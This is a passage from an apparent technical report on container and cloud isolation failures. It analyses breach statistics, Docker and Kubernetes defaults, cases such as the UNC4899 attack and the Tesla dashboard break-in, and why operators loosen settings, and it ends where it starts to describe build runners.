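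Press coverage can blur the categories further. *Wiz*, an ITPro article on the Wiz report, attributes eight in ten cloud breaches to "basic mistakes". That total includes the 40% of breaches that began with a software flaw. Some victims of those breaches had probably neglected an old update, but others had only hours to install a new one.

### Changes from one edition to the next

The ranking in Google's data reversed within a year. In the first half of 2025, weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of cases, misconfigurations for 29.4%, exposed interfaces for 11.8% and third-party software for 2.9%. Software flaws were therefore far behind misconfiguration, whichever coding rule is used. Google Cloud suggests that its safer defaults and better protection of credentials may have closed the easier routes and pushed attackers towards software.

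These percentages may be based on few cases. Google's published shares would fit totals of 34 cases in the first half and 81 in the second, although larger totals would fit too. If the totals were 34 and 81, misconfigurations would have risen from 10 cases to 17 while their share fell, and that fall could easily be due to chance. Software cases would have risen from 1 to 36, which is too large an increase to be due to chance.

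A few widely exploited flaws could account for much of that increase. Google names React2Shell, a flaw in the React web toolkit, and another in the wiki program XWiki. Attackers were installing cryptocurrency miners through React2Shell within about 48 hours of its disclosure, and Wiz counted more than 60 campaigns that used it over roughly a week. Because shares add up to 100%, a burst of attacks like this lowers misconfiguration's share of incidents even if operators make as many mistakes as before.

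Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), an unofficial post by a Google insider, warns against a different explanation, that AI is producing more zero-days. It suggests that "a dozen more mundane answers" may be correct.

Wiz reports that the share attributed to exposed secrets more than doubled, from 9% in late 2024 to 21% in 2025, but part of that increase may come from a change in categories. The late 2024 chart has nine categories and the 2025 chart has five. Brute force (guessing passwords), at 6%, and the use of valid accounts, at 3%, are among those missing from the newer chart. If Wiz moved both into exposed secrets, the comparable increase was from 18% to 21%.

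Verizon's data gives the best evidence that exploitation has become more common. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The latest breakdown covers nearly 20,000 breaches, so the rise can't be due to chance, but it might be partly due to a change in which organisations contributed cases.

### Known flaws and zero-days

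Google Cloud found that attackers mainly used known flaws, so a high share for exploitation doesn't mean that zero-days are common. Verizon's figures suggest that many known flaws went unfixed. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in their systems that were listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

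Mandiant's cases are a partial exception. The flaws its investigators saw most often in 2025 were zero-days when attackers first exploited them. These flaws were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which large organisations use for business data and documents.

At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and Google tracked six more using it afterwards. A count that labels each flaw once would put all these groups in the same category, although the later six used a known vulnerability.

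Sources also use the term "zero-day" differently. Wiz calls React2Shell a zero-day, but reports that the first hours after its disclosure on 3 December were relatively quiet and that attacks surged the next day, when somebody published exploit code. By the definitions used here, those attacks exploited a known vulnerability, even though operators had very little time to respond.

All the flaws named here are in internet-facing applications, not in container runtimes, kernels or hypervisors. An intruder who exploits React2Shell can run code wherever the vulnerable website runs, but if that is a well-restricted container, the intruder still has to find a way out. The rise in exploitation is therefore weak evidence about escape flaws, which have far fewer confirmed attacks.

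### Who gets counted

Google's data covers attacks on its own customers, who use its default settings, so its misconfiguration rate may not apply to other clouds. Wiz relies on published incidents, which probably overrepresent large or unusual attacks compared with hijackings of a single server. Mandiant's figures cover only targeted attacks on victims that hired outside investigators.

Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Hijacking a host just to mine cryptocurrency doesn't meet that test, and most attackers in the 2022 Docker honeypot wanted to mine. Verizon's breach figures would therefore omit many attacks that begin with an open management interface.

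The four counts also overlap. Mandiant belongs to Google Cloud and contributes to its reports, and React2Shell appears in the Google, Wiz and Mandiant reports. Agreement among the four reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent samples. Google and Wiz also sell security products, and Google credits its own work for the fall in misconfigurations.

Surveys give much higher figures for misconfiguration, partly because they count affected firms rather than incidents. In a Red Hat survey, 78% of firms reported a misconfiguration incident. A firm that had nine break-ins through stolen passwords and one through a misconfiguration would count towards the 78%, although misconfiguration caused only a tenth of its break-ins. Respondents may also count a dangerous setting found in an audit as an incident, even if no intruder ever used it. Red Hat's figure is evidence that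 misconfigurations are widespread, but it can't be compared with the 19% or 21% in the incident counts.

### From initial access to crossing a boundary

Initial access is the wrong thing to count, as the Python service shows. The service runs strangers' scripts by design, so a hostile user can run code without a stolen password or a software flaw. The important question is whether the script can then cause an isolation failure.

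An intruder can break into a network through one weakness and escape a container through another. Google Cloud describes a 2025 attack on a cryptocurrency organisation, which it attributes with moderate confidence to UNC4899, a North Korean state-sponsored group. The attackers persuaded a developer to download an archive, supposedly for an open-source project. The developer copied it from a personal device to a work computer and ran the malicious code it contained, which gave the attackers access to the company's network.

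| What the attackers did next | Cause under the scheme |
|---|---|
| Entered the company's cloud, probably with the developer's open sessions and credentials | Exposed credential |
| Changed settings so that the software-deployment system wrote its access tokens to the logs, then took a powerful one | Exposed credential |
| Used the token to enter a privileged pod and break out of its container | Misconfiguration, if the pod didn't need privileged mode |
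| Read a database password from another workload's environment variables | Exposed credential |

With the database password, the attackers reset the passwords of several valuable customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars. A count of incidents by initial access method would record the whole attack as social engineering, which isn't one of the five causes. It would leave out the privileged pod and the exposed database password, both of which were essential to the attack as it happened.

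Google's forensic analysis suggests that the attackers may not have used a kernel exploit. They used the stolen token's permissions and the pod's privileged mode to get the same result as an escape through a software flaw. The pod enforced network rules and balanced traffic across the cluster, so its operator may have had a good reason to run it in privileged mode. In that case, the main mistake was letting the deployment system's token access the pod.

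Choosing a single cause for this attack would be arbitrary. Better training might have stopped it at the start, a token with narrower permissions might have stopped it midway, and keeping the password out of the environment variables might have protected the accounts at the end. An incident count that records one cause per case omits at least two of these weaknesses.

### Figures for container escapes

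None of the four reports gives a count of container escapes. *M-Trends* comes closest, because it lists how often Mandiant's investigators saw techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK has an entry for escaping to the host, but it isn't in Mandiant's list for 2025.

Other container-related techniques do appear, at very low rates. Mandiant lists credential theft through a container interface at 1.2%. It lists deploying a container, running commands through a container management service, and stealing credentials from a cloud metadata service at 0.2% each.

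The listed percentages fit a total of about 412 intrusions, so 0.2% is probably one case and 1.2% is probably five. With so few container cases, the absence of escapes is only weak evidence that escapes are rare where containers are common. Investigators can also miss an escape that leaves few traces.

In the list, intruders exploited software flaws to gain higher privileges in 1.0% of intrusions, or about four. These could include a container escape through a kernel exploit or an attack by an ordinary user on a Windows computer. Intruders stole unsecured credentials about ten times as often, in 10.4% of intrusions. These figures cover all kinds of system, but they suggest that once inside, intruders find unsecured credentials much more often than they need an exploit to gain more access.

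Wiz also publishes data on what intruders do after they enter a cloud environment, based on serious alerts from the systems it monitors. The ten most common actions include changing user accounts, which ranks first, and stealing unsecured credentials, but not escaping from containers. Wiz concludes that intruders concentrate on cloud identities and services instead of moving from host to host. However, the alerts include failed attempts and cover only what Wiz's tools detect.

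Virtual machines appear more often in Mandiant's cases, but attackers usually reach them through the systems that manage them. Mandiant saw intruders use a hypervisor's command line in 2.2% of intrusions, about nine cases. In one group of attacks, intruders probably stole valid credentials from a network device and used them to log in to the VMware servers that managed the victim's virtual machines. They cloned machines that held passwords and login systems, and read the data from the clones without switching them on, which avoided the security software inside.

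Anyone who controls the management server can copy the virtual machines' disks, so the separation between the machines offered no protection in those attacks. The intruders didn't need a hypervisor flaw, and no code escaped from a virtual machine, so a count of hypervisor escapes wouldn't include these attacks.

Comparing the causes of isolation failure would require a dataset that records, for each incident, where the intruder's code was running, what restrictions applied to it, what it reached next, which weakness it used and every contributing cause. Google's account of the UNC4899 attack has most of these details, but it describes only one incident.

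## Insecure defaults and the move to secure ones

An insecure default can affect far more systems than one operator's mistake, because everyone who installs the software starts with it. To remove it, operators have to know that the setting exists, recognise that it is unsafe for their program, and change it without breaking anything. Many leave it in place. Liu and colleagues found that three quarters of open-source projects with containers left capabilities unconfigured, and Datadog found that 97% of organisations using Azure's AI services kept the permanent keys that Azure generates. Some of these operators may have checked the default and accepted it, but the figures don't show how many.

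Many insecure defaults do little harm, so a count of them can mislead. Cloud Native Now's *Insecure Defaults Remain a Threat for Kubernetes* describes a study of Helm charts in which 47.9% of the problems came from insecure defaults. The most common was improper use of the default namespace. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named group of workloads, unrelated to kernel namespaces.) Putting all workloads in one namespace makes access rules harder to write, but it doesn't by itself give a container access to its host.

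### Docker's engine and its network interface

Docker's engine still runs as root unless the operator chooses rootless mode. According to TechTarget, that mode was experimental in version 19.03 and became generally available in version 20.10, in December 2020. It must be installed separately and requires, among other things, a helper package and a reserved range of at least 65,536 user IDs. Docker's *Rootless mode* warns that an ordinary engine already on the machine keeps running as root until the operator disables it. An operator who forgets that step has two engines, and anyone who can use the ordinary engine's socket can still control the host.

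Since version 1.10, released in 2016, Docker has also been able to put containers in a user namespace while the engine runs as root, but this is off by default. Docker does apply its built-in system-call filter to every container unless the operator turns it off. The reason for the difference is probably compatibility, since the filter blocks calls that few programs make, whereas a user namespace changes which files a container can read and write in a shared directory.

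The network interface changed much earlier. At first the engine listened on a network port that only programs on the same machine could reach. A malicious web page could still send it commands through a developer's browser, so in version 0.5.2 Docker moved the interface to the Docker socket, where file permissions control access. Since then operators have had to open the network interface deliberately, but the engine didn't require certificates when they did.

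Docker has spent years closing that gap. Karlsson (2024) added a formal deprecation notice for unauthenticated connections in version 26.0. Docker's *Deprecated Engine Features* originally set removal for version 27.0. A later edition moves the target to version 28.0 but still lists the feature as "deprecated" rather than "removed", even though version 29.0 is out.

Docker's documentation is also inconsistent about when an insecurely configured engine now fails to start. The security guide says this happens whenever the engine is exposed without encryption. The list of deprecated features is narrower, saying that since version 27.0 the engine fails to start if the operator explicitly turns off encryption or certificate checks while accepting remote connections. The planned requirement for certificates also exempts connections from the host itself. Either way, the change protects only operators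 who upgrade.

### Anonymous access and the Tesla break-in

Early versions of Kubernetes relied heavily on network restrictions to keep out unauthorized users. The API server carried out any request sent to one of its ports, without checking who had sent it. By default, only programs on the same machine could reach this port, but some operators opened it to other machines. Kubernetes deprecated the port in v1.10 (2018) and removed it in v1.20 (2020).

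The kubelet, the agent on each machine, also accepted anonymous requests by default. When it is configured through a file, now the usual method, it rejects them by default. The API server still answers some anonymous requests, but on a cluster with normal access controls an anonymous user can learn little more than its version and whether it is working. This helps explain why internet scans find hundreds of thousands of API servers that respond, but far fewer that carry out anonymous commands.

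The best-known break-in of this kind involved the Kubernetes dashboard, a web page for managing a cluster. In February 2018 the cloud security company RedLock reported that intruders had entered a Kubernetes dashboard at Tesla that had no password and were mining cryptocurrency on Tesla's machines. One pod held keys to Tesla's AWS account, which gave access to stored vehicle data.

Early versions of the dashboard had no login page, and later versions had one that visitors could skip. Somebody still had to make the dashboard reachable from the internet, so the break-in probably combined an insecure default with a misconfiguration. The AWS keys were exposed credentials. The intruders could reach the data without escaping from a container.

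### What an ordinary pod receives

Suppose the operator of the Python service installs Kubernetes v1.37, released in August 2026, and keeps its defaults. Unless the installer or cloud provider has changed the settings, the pod that runs a stranger's script has the following weaknesses.

| Default | Risk from a hostile script | Safer option | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The container shares the host's user IDs | After an escape, root in the container is root on the host | User namespaces, stable in v1.36 (2026) | Request one for each pod |
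| A service-account token is among the container's files | The script can use the account's permissions | An opt-out, added in v1.6 (2017) | Turn off the token for the account or pod |
| The cluster accepts any pod, including privileged ones | A script with permission to create pods can take over a host | Pod Security Admission, stable in v1.25 (2022) | Set a security level for each namespace |
| No system-call filter | The script can reach more kernel flaws | A default filter for all pods, stable in v1.27 (2023) | Turn it on for each machine |
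| Every pod can connect to every other pod | The script can attack other programs in the cluster | Network policies, stable in v1.7 (2017) | Write the policies and install network software that enforces them |

Kubernetes has kept the token but made it less dangerous. Expiring tokens became the default in v1.21 (2021), and v1.24 stopped creating a permanent token for every new service account.

By default, a Kubernetes cluster accepts any pod. Kubernetes first offered PodSecurityPolicy to restrict pods, but it was awkward to adopt. If an operator turned it on before writing any policies, the cluster refused new pods, and the policy that applied to a pod could depend on the permissions of whoever created it. Kubernetes deprecated PodSecurityPolicy in v1.21 and removed it in v1.25. Operators who upgraded without a replacement lost the restrictions they had set.

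Pod Security Admission, the replacement, applies one of three levels called the Pod Security Standards. "Privileged" allows everything. "Baseline" blocks the known routes to the host, such as privileged mode, host namespaces and shared host directories. "Restricted" also requires a non-root user and a system-call filter. Operators can test the change more easily by having the cluster warn about violations before it starts to reject pods. But a namespace without a chosen level gets "privileged", so the default remains as open as before.

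A feature that reached beta in Kubernetes v1.37 could make it practical to start clusters with stricter policies. Policies are normally stored in the same database as everything else the cluster manages, where an administrator or intruder with enough rights can delete them. The API server can now load policies from files on disk, enforce them from the moment it starts, and use them to protect other policies from changes (Kubernetes, 2026). The operator, or a company that runs clusters for customers, still has to supply the files.

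### User namespaces from proposal to stable release

User namespaces took almost ten years to become a stable feature of Kubernetes. The dates come from Kubernetes (2025) and later announcements.

| Stage | Release | State |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Late 2016 | Under discussion |
| Alpha | v1.25 (2022) | Off by default |
| Beta | v1.30 (2024) | Off by default |
| Beta | v1.33 (2025) | Available by default, but each pod must request it |
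| Stable | v1.36 (2026) | Each pod must still request it |

File ownership caused much of the delay. A container in a user namespace uses high-numbered accounts on the host. Files in an attached volume belonged to other accounts, so Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file before the container could use them, which made start-up extremely slow on large volumes. According to Kubernetes (2026), a feature introduced in Linux 5.12 solved the problem. The kernel now translates the owners' account numbers when it attaches the volume and leaves the files on disk unchanged, so large volumes no longer slow start-up.

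In *User Namespaces enabled by default!*, Kubernetes (2025) explains that "enabled by default" means operators no longer need to turn on a cluster-wide switch before pods can use user namespaces. Pods that don't request a user namespace run as they did before, so an operator who upgraded to v1.33 or v1.36 without changing any manifests gained no protection from the feature.

A pod that requests a user namespace has a weaker root user, and its capabilities apply only to its own resources. For example, a network tool with NET_ADMIN can reconfigure the container's network without gaining power over the host's. Some programs that once needed a fully privileged container can run in such a pod instead.

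Kubernetes can also run its own node software, including the kubelet and runc, as an ordinary user. This addresses a different weakness, because that software normally runs as root on the host and has had escape flaws. Kubernetes (2026) lists flaws in runc, containerd, the kubelet and CRI-O, another program that starts containers. One of these, from 2026, let specially written image labels make containerd run commands on the host. When the node software runs as an ordinary user, such an attack reaches that user's account instead of the whole machine.

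Work on this rootless mode began in 2018. The mode entered Kubernetes as an alpha feature in v1.22 and reached beta in v1.37. Its switch is now on by default, but it mainly makes the kubelet tolerate certain permission errors. The operator still has to create the user namespace outside Kubernetes, so existing clusters continue to run their node software as root. Rootless mode also doesn't protect against kernel flaws, and Kubernetes recommends combining it with a system-call filter.

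### Why safer defaults take so long

A stricter default can break software that used to work. Before version 1.37, Kubernetes relabelled every file in a volume for SELinux, and pods with different labels could share the volume on one machine. It now mounts the whole volume with a single label if the storage driver supports this, so some of those pods may fail to start. The change affects only clusters with SELinux, and operators can restore the old behaviour for one pod or, until v1.38, for the whole cluster. Security changes can break workloads in the same way, though this one was not meant to close a security gap.

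Suppliers introduce changes in stages. A Kubernetes feature usually starts as opt-in, is turned on by default once more people have tested it, and later can no longer be turned off. The project's rules also slow the removal of old interfaces. A stable interface can't be deprecated until a newer stable version exists, and each has a guaranteed minimum lifetime (Kubernetes, 2026). Docker's policy normally keeps a deprecated feature for at least one more stable release. These promises let companies upgrade without rewriting everything, which matters because an operator who fears a broken upgrade may stay on an old version with known flaws.

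Changes that don't break old requests can roll out faster. Monitoring tools used to need a broad permission on the kubelet that also let them run commands in other containers. Narrower permissions were opt-in in v1.32, on by default in v1.33 and stable in v1.36, a span of less than a year and a half (Kubernetes, 2026). The broad permission still exists, so a tool that already holds it is no safer until its operator or publisher replaces that permission with narrower ones.

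### Helm charts that bring their own defaults

Operators often install software on Kubernetes through a Helm chart, whose publisher chooses many of the settings. A chart can override a secure Kubernetes default, and upgrading Kubernetes doesn't correct the chart's setting.

Microsoft researchers Katchinskiy and Weizman (2025) warn in *The Risk of Default Configuration* that ready-made charts "often prioritize ease of use over security", and conclude that many applications are therefore misconfigured from the start. According to CyberMaterial, their three examples are Apache Pinot, Meshery and Selenium Grid. Apache Pinot, a database for analysing large amounts of data, exposed its main services without authentication. Meshery, a tool for managing clusters, let anyone sign up for an account. These examples show how serious insecure defaults can be, but three selected applications can't show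 how common they are.

A year later Microsoft (2026) described a more complete failure in Mage AI, an open-source tool for building data and AI pipelines. Its official chart put the program's web page on the internet without a login. The page let visitors run shell commands that could use a service account with rights equivalent to a cluster administrator's. Microsoft found such installations in use and reports that attackers exploited them.

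Kubernetes normally gives a service account very few rights, so the chart had replaced a safe default with a dangerous one. An attacker with the rights the chart granted could usually take over a host by creating a privileged pod, no matter how tightly the operator had restricted Mage AI's own container.

### Whether new defaults reduce break-ins

Studies of changed defaults mostly measure how many systems have the safer setting, not how many intrusions it prevents. For example, Datadog found that newer AWS machines require session tokens more often than older ones. New defaults probably contributed to this difference, but newer machines may also belong to more careful operators.

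Docker's stricter treatment of network connections has had no obvious effect on the number of exposed engines. Scans found around 500 in 2022 and, apparently, in 2025, after Docker released version 27.0. Different organisations ran the scans, so a comparison could easily miss a modest change. It may also be too early to see an effect, since many exposed engines in the 2022 scan were already years out of date.

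In the 2022 honeypot, rootless mode protected hosts from TeamTNT's Alpine attacks, which is better evidence that a safer setting works once it is in place. But the researchers chose rootless mode themselves, so the result doesn't show how many operators would keep it, or how many programs would break, if Docker made it the default.

### Supplier or operator

CISA's voluntary *Secure by Design* guidance, first published with partner agencies in April 2023, gives suppliers more responsibility for their customers' security. It recommends that they ship products with the important protections already on, at no extra charge. It also suggests replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of relaxing each setting.

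Cloud companies usually describe security as a shared responsibility. In AWS's version, the company protects the buildings, hardware and basic services, and the customer protects whatever it runs on them, including permissions and network rules. AWS took this position after the Capital One breach.

Operators know things that suppliers can't, such as whether a workload needs privileged mode. A storage driver may need it and a stranger's Python script never does, but Kubernetes can't reliably distinguish them without instructions. However, operators can act only on what they know, and none of those who answered the honeypot researchers' survey had exposed a Kubernetes interface on purpose.

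A supplier can make a risky feature safer without forbidding it, by requiring the operator to choose a password before the program starts or to supply certificates before the engine accepts remote commands. This takes each operator some effort, but it means access is left open only if someone chooses to leave it open.

Open-source software complicates the division because several suppliers may be involved. The Kubernetes project sets the original defaults, a cloud company may change them for its managed service, and a chart's publisher adds others. For Mage AI, the chart's publisher was best placed to act because one release could have added a login and removed the administrator rights for every new installation. Flat networking is harder for a supplier to fix. A supplier could block all traffic between pods by default, but only the operator knows which connections the Python service needs.

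## Why operators weaken isolation and how settings drift

Even with safer defaults, operators can still loosen a container's restrictions, and they often have a practical reason to do so. Any restriction can block something that the program in the container needs. When that happens, the program fails and somebody complains, whereas nobody notices excess access unless an intruder uses it. Settings therefore tend to drift towards more access, even when nobody is careless.

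### From a failed job to a broad grant

Operators often start weakening isolation when a program fails inside its container. The kernel may return only a short error such as "operation not permitted", which can come from a missing capability or from the system-call filter. The operator could test the restrictions one by one to find the cause, but privileged mode lifts nearly all of them at once, so the program usually works on the first try. Nobody then has a reason to go back and tighten the settings, because the program runs the same way with excess access as with just enough.

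Other software also reports configuration errors poorly. Zhang and Ernst (2015) built a tool that puts deliberate mistakes into a program's configuration and analyses the resulting messages. In four mature systems, it found 43 inadequate messages, 25 missing and 18 ambiguous. The tool tested configuration errors in general, so the result doesn't show how often messages about permission errors are unclear.

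*How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) examined 486 posts, mainly from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites, about systems that wrongly refused access. In 38.1% of cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration, often through trial and error. People who ask for help in public may have harder problems than average, so the rate for all such fixes could be lower.

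The Helm charts that Ghorab and colleagues compared fit this pattern. Stable versions had fixed 55% of the early faults in resource limits and health checks, which can make a program crash or stall, but only 16% of the early faults in access and privileges, which rarely cause either problem.

### An image build that needs the engine

The team behind the Python service might rebuild its container image every night, in a job that runs in a restricted container. If a developer changes the job to use Docker's command-line program, the job fails because it can't connect to the engine. According to the error message, the engine may not be running. The engine is running on the host, but the job's container has no access to the Docker socket.

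The broad fix is to share the socket with the job, which takes one line and lets the build succeed immediately. Any code in the job can then take over the host, including code from a package that the build downloads. A year later, the build's output will look the same whether or not the job still has this access.

A narrower fix would let the job assemble and upload an image without giving it control of the host's engine. The team could use BuildKit in rootless mode, which requires installing another tool, rewriting the build command and loosening the system-call filter so that the job can create namespaces. The looser filter exposes more kernel code, but the job can't take over the host just by sending commands to the engine. The team can also limit the job's upload credential to one image.

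Both fixes give the team a working image, but the narrow one may take hours of testing. A developer who shares the socket as a temporary fix has to remember to replace it, then justify spending time on a build that already works.

### What operators report

Much of the evidence on configuration errors comes from failures that somebody noticed. *Systems Approaches to Tackling Configuration Errors* (Xu and Zhou, 2015) calls configuration errors one of the dominant causes of system failures, and *Proactive Approaches to Dealing with Configuration Errors* (Xu and Zhou) reports that they made up 27% of customer-support issues at a major storage company. Counts like these will mostly miss excessive permissions, which often keep a program from failing and so are unlikely to produce a support request.

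*An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) found that more than 65% of the problems it studied were difficulties, such as finding the right setting or choosing its value, rather than errors. Administrators searched the web before consulting the manual. In the image-build example, the first working answer an administrator finds might be to share the socket.

For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues asked operators about their own experience. They interviewed six people, recruited through a chat channel for German network operators, and used their answers to design an online survey. The survey ran for a month in mid-2017 and received usable answers from 221 current and former operators, nearly half of them working in Germany.

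77% of these operators said they had made a security misconfiguration when asked in general terms, and 89% said so when the survey listed specific mistakes. Only 31% said one of their misconfigurations had led to a security incident. The researchers define misconfiguration more broadly than the five-cause scheme does, because they include missing security updates.

The survey also asked which factors had contributed to the misconfigurations that operators had come across. Each operator could choose several.

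| Factor | Share of operators who had encountered it |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 79% |
| One person with sole responsibility | 77% |
| Lack of experience | 76% |
| Insufficient quality assurance | 73% |
| Unqualified leadership | 39% |
| Financial decisions | 31% |

The interviews suggest how these factors combine. A database team leader said that with a new system, "getting it working is usually more important than figuring out which switches are there". A network engineer described misconfiguring a firewall and exposing many internal hospital systems. The engineer was fairly new to the profession, had received very little training, and worked for a manager who expected staff to figure things out for themselves.

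The survey relies on volunteers' memories and wasn't specifically about containers. *Managing Security Issues in Software Containers* (Sroor, Mohanani and colleagues, 2025) reports two interview studies of people who worked with containers, the first with 15 people in 2022 and 2023 and the second with another 20 in late 2024. Participants in the first study agreed that misconfiguration was the most common recurring security problem. A chief technology officer said developers want to finish tasks as quickly and easily as possible, "meaning insecure shortcuts in most cases". The second study found that budget constraints often leave developers to test their own containers without clearly knowing how to measure security.

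Hardening a system, or making it more secure, can also go wrong. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer et al., 2025) analysed 316 Stack Exchange posts about hardening. In 19 of them, somebody had applied a measure without understanding its effect. One person was following instructions to block network traffic by default and immediately lost the remote connection to the server. Such an experience may make an operator more reluctant to add restrictions later. Only 22 of the posts concerned virtual machines or containers, so the findings apply more to hardening in general.

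The newest figures come from Liu and colleagues, who examined container projects and found that 53% set at least some security options, about twice the share that set capabilities. The researchers infer that developers are more likely to use coarse settings than fine ones, but they examined configuration files and didn't ask the developers why.

### How settings drift

Configuration drift occurs when a running system gradually departs from its approved settings. Sharing one socket may be a small change, but several such changes can give the system far more access than anyone approved.

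Emergencies are one source of drift. During an outage, an engineer might turn on privileged mode for a running Kubernetes workload so a diagnostic tool can work. Kubernetes replaces the workload's pods with privileged ones, but the manifest in the team's repository stays the same. The next routine update may not undo the change, because the usual update command doesn't change settings that have never been in the manifest.

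Copying templates spreads settings to programs that don't need them. A team might base a new service on the manifest of a monitoring agent that uses host networking, and the new service gets host networking even though no one chose it. Online tutorials can have the same effect. One operator interviewed by Dietrich and colleagues complained about published instructions that give every user full access to every file in a folder.

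Exceptions to security settings can remain in place after they are no longer needed. An operator might set one Kubernetes namespace to the "privileged" security level so that a storage driver can run there. If the driver later moves and the operator forgets to restore the stricter level, the next program in that namespace can also run in privileged mode.

A container can also gain access without any change to its own settings. The Python service might start on a network that contains only its results database. If another team later connects a payroll system to that network, a stranger's script may be able to reach the payroll system. One of the operators interviewed said they had not known about a Windows print server, unpatched for years, until a worm infected it.

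Security improvements can drift away as well. Some operators in the survey reported protective changes that lasted for a while before somebody reversed them.

### Measuring drift

Researchers can measure drift by comparing the settings declared in a team's files with those of the running system. They first have to exclude harmless differences, such as default values that Kubernetes fills in automatically. The drift rate also depends on whether they count settings or clusters. If ten clusters have 3,000 settings in total, and three settings differ from the files, each in a different cluster, the drift rate is 0.1% of settings but 30% of clusters.

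This comparison finds only some kinds of drift, because a file can match the running system and still be wrong.

| Source of drift | Do the files and the running system differ? | Better comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change by hand | Yes, until somebody updates the file or reverses the change | The files against the running system |
| Copied template | Usually not | The container's access against what its program needs |
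| Exception without an expiry date | Usually not | The exception against its original reason |
| New service on an old network | Usually not | What the container can reach now against what it could reach at approval |

The large studies of container settings don't give a drift rate. Some counted settings in public files and others examined running systems, but they covered different organisations, so the gap between their figures can't show how far any one system's settings have drifted from its files.

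Datadog found that older AWS machines require session tokens less often than new ones, but this difference isn't a measure of drift either. Many of the older machines had probably kept their original settings while the recommended settings became stricter. Comparing those machines with their own configuration files would show no drift, even though their settings were outdated.

### Operator error or organisational pressure

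One explanation for weak isolation is that operators lack knowledge or make mistakes, and organisations often prefer this explanation after an incident. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax lost the personal data of more than 140 million Americans through a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Dietrich and colleagues recount that the company blamed one employee for failing to install the patch.

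The other explanation is that ordinary working conditions lead competent people to take risks. Jens Rasmussen developed this idea in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), which describes work as taking place within three limits: economic failure, an unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work towards the limit of safe performance, often in small steps that seem reasonable at the time. In the image-build example, the deadline and the extra work both favour sharing the socket.

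*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how a group can stop noticing the risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. But those flights had returned safely, and the organisation came to treat the damage as acceptable, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. Something similar could happen with the nightly build if a year without trouble persuaded the team to make the shared socket its standard template.

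The explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Operator error | Rasmussen's migration | Vaughan's normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes weakenings much less common | Does little while the narrow fix still costs more time | Does little if colleagues teach the exceptions as normal practice |
| Tooling | Clear errors and warnings prevent most mistakes | Works if it makes the narrow fix quicker, but people bypass it if it slows them down | Warnings lose their effect once people regard them as routine |
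| Deadlines | Matter mainly by causing slips | Make weakenings more common | May prompt the first exception, which then continues without a deadline |

The survey supports both main explanations. Operators chose lack of knowledge about as often as sole responsibility, and the hospital case shows that the two can be hard to separate. The engineer made the mistake, but the employer had provided little training. Better training would probably have helped, as the error explanation predicts, but the engineer's manager would have had to make time for it.

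There is some evidence of economic pressure too. Time pressure ranked third among the organisational factors in the survey, just behind sole responsibility and poor quality assurance. One interviewee described a network company that had little reason to pay for automation because the outside consultants it relied on cost a quarter as much as an engineer in Germany. Another said time pressure usually remains after an incident, even if procedures change. These are operators' opinions, though, and the survey didn't compare how often the same people weakened settings with and without a deadline.

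The evidence for normalisation is mixed. Some of the people Sroor and colleagues interviewed assumed containers were secure by default because they had never had a problem, which resembles the reasoning Vaughan describes. Most operators in the earlier survey had made a misconfiguration, and fewer than a third knew of a resulting incident, so many could have drawn the same conclusion. However, 82% agreed that discovering a misconfiguration had made them more cautious, and 71% thought their organisation's security had improved afterwards. Strong normalisation should have made operators less concerned about mistakes that had done no harm.

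Embarrassment also fits poorly with Vaughan's account, in which people discuss a deviation openly because they consider it acceptable. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, cites a study in which shame affected people's willingness to disclose and correct security errors. People who hide a setting probably know it is wrong. The shared socket in a team's official template is more likely to reflect normalisation than a port that one engineer opened and never mentioned.

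Better tools could help under any of these explanations, provided that operators use them. The survey found that most operators distrust their tools and that the distrust grows with experience. On a scale from -2 to 2, the average score fell from 0.4 among operators with less than a year in the job to -1.03 among those with more than 20 years. Another warning from a tool may therefore have little effect on experienced operators.

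*Multiview* describes a tool that tries different ways to resolve a refused request, looks for changes that grant as few permissions as possible, and shows how each change would affect access across the whole system. The researchers tested it with 20 participants on five real-world cases. The tool built by Liu and colleagues does a similar job for capabilities and takes a few minutes on the largest projects they tried. Because such tools save operators effort as well as supplying knowledge they may lack, their success wouldn't show whether ignorance or effort had caused the problem.

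A company could learn more about why its operators grant broad access by comparing the dates of those grants with its release deadlines, and the grants made by new staff with those made by experienced staff. It could also give every exception an expiry date. The nightly build would fail when its access to the socket expired, and somebody would have to decide whether to renew or replace that access, although a team under pressure might renew it every time without reviewing it.

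## Build runners that execute untrusted code

The nightly job that rebuilds the Python service's image needs a runner, a machine or container that runs build and test jobs for a code repository. A runner has to work as a sandbox because a build runs a lot of code the team didn't write, such as downloaded packages and changes proposed by strangers. Many runners also hold credentials that can publish software. An intruder who steals such a credential can attack everyone who installs that software without compromising the runner's host.

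### A build job from start to finish

Suppose the team uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A file in the repository, called a workflow, lists the events that start it and the jobs to run. Each job is a series of steps, and some steps call actions, which are ready-made components that other people publish.

| Stage | What happens | Where untrusted code can meet a credential |
|---|---|---|
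| Trigger | A schedule, an accepted change or a proposed change starts the workflow | An outsider may be able to start a job |
| Checkout | The runner downloads the code | The code may be the outsider's version |
| Secrets | GitHub supplies a job token and any keys the workflow requests | The keys are now on the same machine as the code |
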